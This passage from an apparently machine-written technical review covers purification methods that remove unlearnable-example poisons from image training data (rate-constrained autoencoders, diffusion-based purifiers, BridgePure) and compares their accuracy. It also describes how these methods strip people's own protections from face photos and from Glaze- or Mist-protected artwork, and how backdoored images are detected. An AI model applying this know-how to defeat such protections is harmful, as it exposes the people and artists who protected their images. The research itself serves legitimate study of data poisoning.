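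For every poison, the paper lists the same accuracy for AVATAR as for ECLIPSE's diffusion stage. This suggests that the comparison used the model trained on few images, which would explain why AVATAR did much worse there than in its original tests. JPEG averaged 79.5% over these poisons and an adaptive one, compared with 83.7% for ECLIPSE. In a smaller ImageNet comparison with the same type of network, the averages were nearly equal, at 61.9% for JPEG and 62.1% for ECLIPSE. ECLIPSE reached 82.6% on the adaptive poison, but the attacker optimised that poison against a classifier adapted from the diffusion network, without going through the full purification.

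Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Purify Unlearnable Examples via Rate-Constrained Variational Autoencoders*, need no clean images at all. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short random code z and rebuilds it. They train one on the poisoned data with the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max(KL(z ‖ N(0, I)), target)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalises codes that contain more information than the target allows, so the network has to discard some information.

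Their theory explains why it tends to leave out the poison. Effective poisons of this kind give a feature very different values in different classes but nearly the same value within each class. For two classes, let r be half the distance between the class averages divided by the spread within a class. After rescaling, the feature's divergence from a normal distribution lies between ½ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 and ½ln(1 + r²). At r = 10 it is at least 1.6, while at r = 1 it is at most 0.35. A tight limit therefore distorts the strongest poison features most. It would also distort a natural feature that separated the classes equally well, which may be one reason accuracy falls again when the limit is too tight.

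The full method also learns a pattern for each class that helps reconstruct the perturbation, and subtracts the estimated perturbation from the image. Yu and colleagues report 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, up from 84% with the best earlier methods, and 75% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, up from 64%. At equal reconstruction quality, their autoencoder gave higher accuracy than JPEG.

### Removing people's own protection

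The methods above also work against people who poison their own photographs to protect them. In a test by Dolatabadi and colleagues, 50 people in a face-recognition dataset had protected their photographs with changes of up to 16/255. A diffusion model trained on celebrity portraits restored recognition despite every protection except one that left visible patches.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) show in *BridgePure* that someone who can use the protection tool can undo its protection with only a few unprotected images. They run these images through the tool and train a diffusion bridge on the pairs of unprotected and protected versions. A diffusion bridge is a diffusion model that runs between two given images instead of between an image and pure noise. Running it in reverse turns a protected image back into an unprotected one.

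Training on clean CIFAR-10 data gave 94.0% accuracy. With 500 pairs, BridgePure restored accuracy to at least 93.3% for seven of nine protections, and with 4,000 pairs it reached at least 92.9% for all nine. On a face dataset, protection had cut accuracy from 87.8% to between 1.7% and 3.2%, and 4,000 pairs restored it to about 87.5%. The team chose the best of a few settings for each protection, so the figures indicate the harm a leak could do rather than the likely result of a first attempt.

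BridgePure also worked against Glaze and Mist, tools that artists use to stop image generators from copying their style. With only five or ten pairs of paintings, it cleaned 20 protected works well enough that a generator trained on them no longer produced the disruptive patterns.

BridgePure moves protected images closer to the originals, which is rare for a purifier. The other methods in the comparison left the images further from the originals than the protection had. BridgePure can bring them closer because it learns one particular perturbation from examples, whereas the forgetting argument is meant to cover attacks that the defender has never seen.

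Wang, Lu and colleagues suggest that protection services should check who owns an image before processing it. Bhat and colleagues chose not to focus on poisons that prevent learning, partly because these poisons have legitimate uses. Even so, PureGen's EBM raised accuracy on data protected with the neural tangent attack from 11.5% to 85.2%.

### Poisons that look like ordinary data

An image density cannot show that a label is wrong, because a photograph of a stop sign has the same density whether it is labeled "stop" or "speed limit". If the attacker has also put a sticker on the sign, as in BadNets, the image may still be plausible, because real signs have stickers too.

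*DataElixir* (2023) uses purification to find poisoned images. It puts each image through several rounds of noising and denoising, and classifies the intermediate versions with a model trained on the poisoned data. If an image is poisoned, the trigger makes the model predict the attacker's label at first, but the model predicts the true class once the trigger is gone. An image is therefore suspicious if its predicted label changes during these rounds.

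This check works only if the attacker falsified the label. An image of a frog with a Narcissus pattern and the correct label "frog" should keep that label throughout. The check can also raise false alarms, because enough noise changes the class of clean images too, and similar classes are likely to switch first.

Attackers and people protecting their images can also use generative models to make changes that a purifier will preserve. *DiffUE* (2026) alters an image's content through a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes the image as meaningful features and rebuilds it with a diffusion model. The altered images look natural but are meant to remain unlearnable. Such changes can follow the directions in which real images vary, and a denoiser treats variation in those directions as content.

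*Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) also makes its changes in a generative model's internal representation, to stop image generators from learning a person's appearance. It reports that the protection survives DiffPure, and its examples use 15 purification steps. If these are steps of the usual 1,000-step schedule, they add noise only about as large as changing each pixel value by 8/255. AVATAR's 100 steps would be a harder test.
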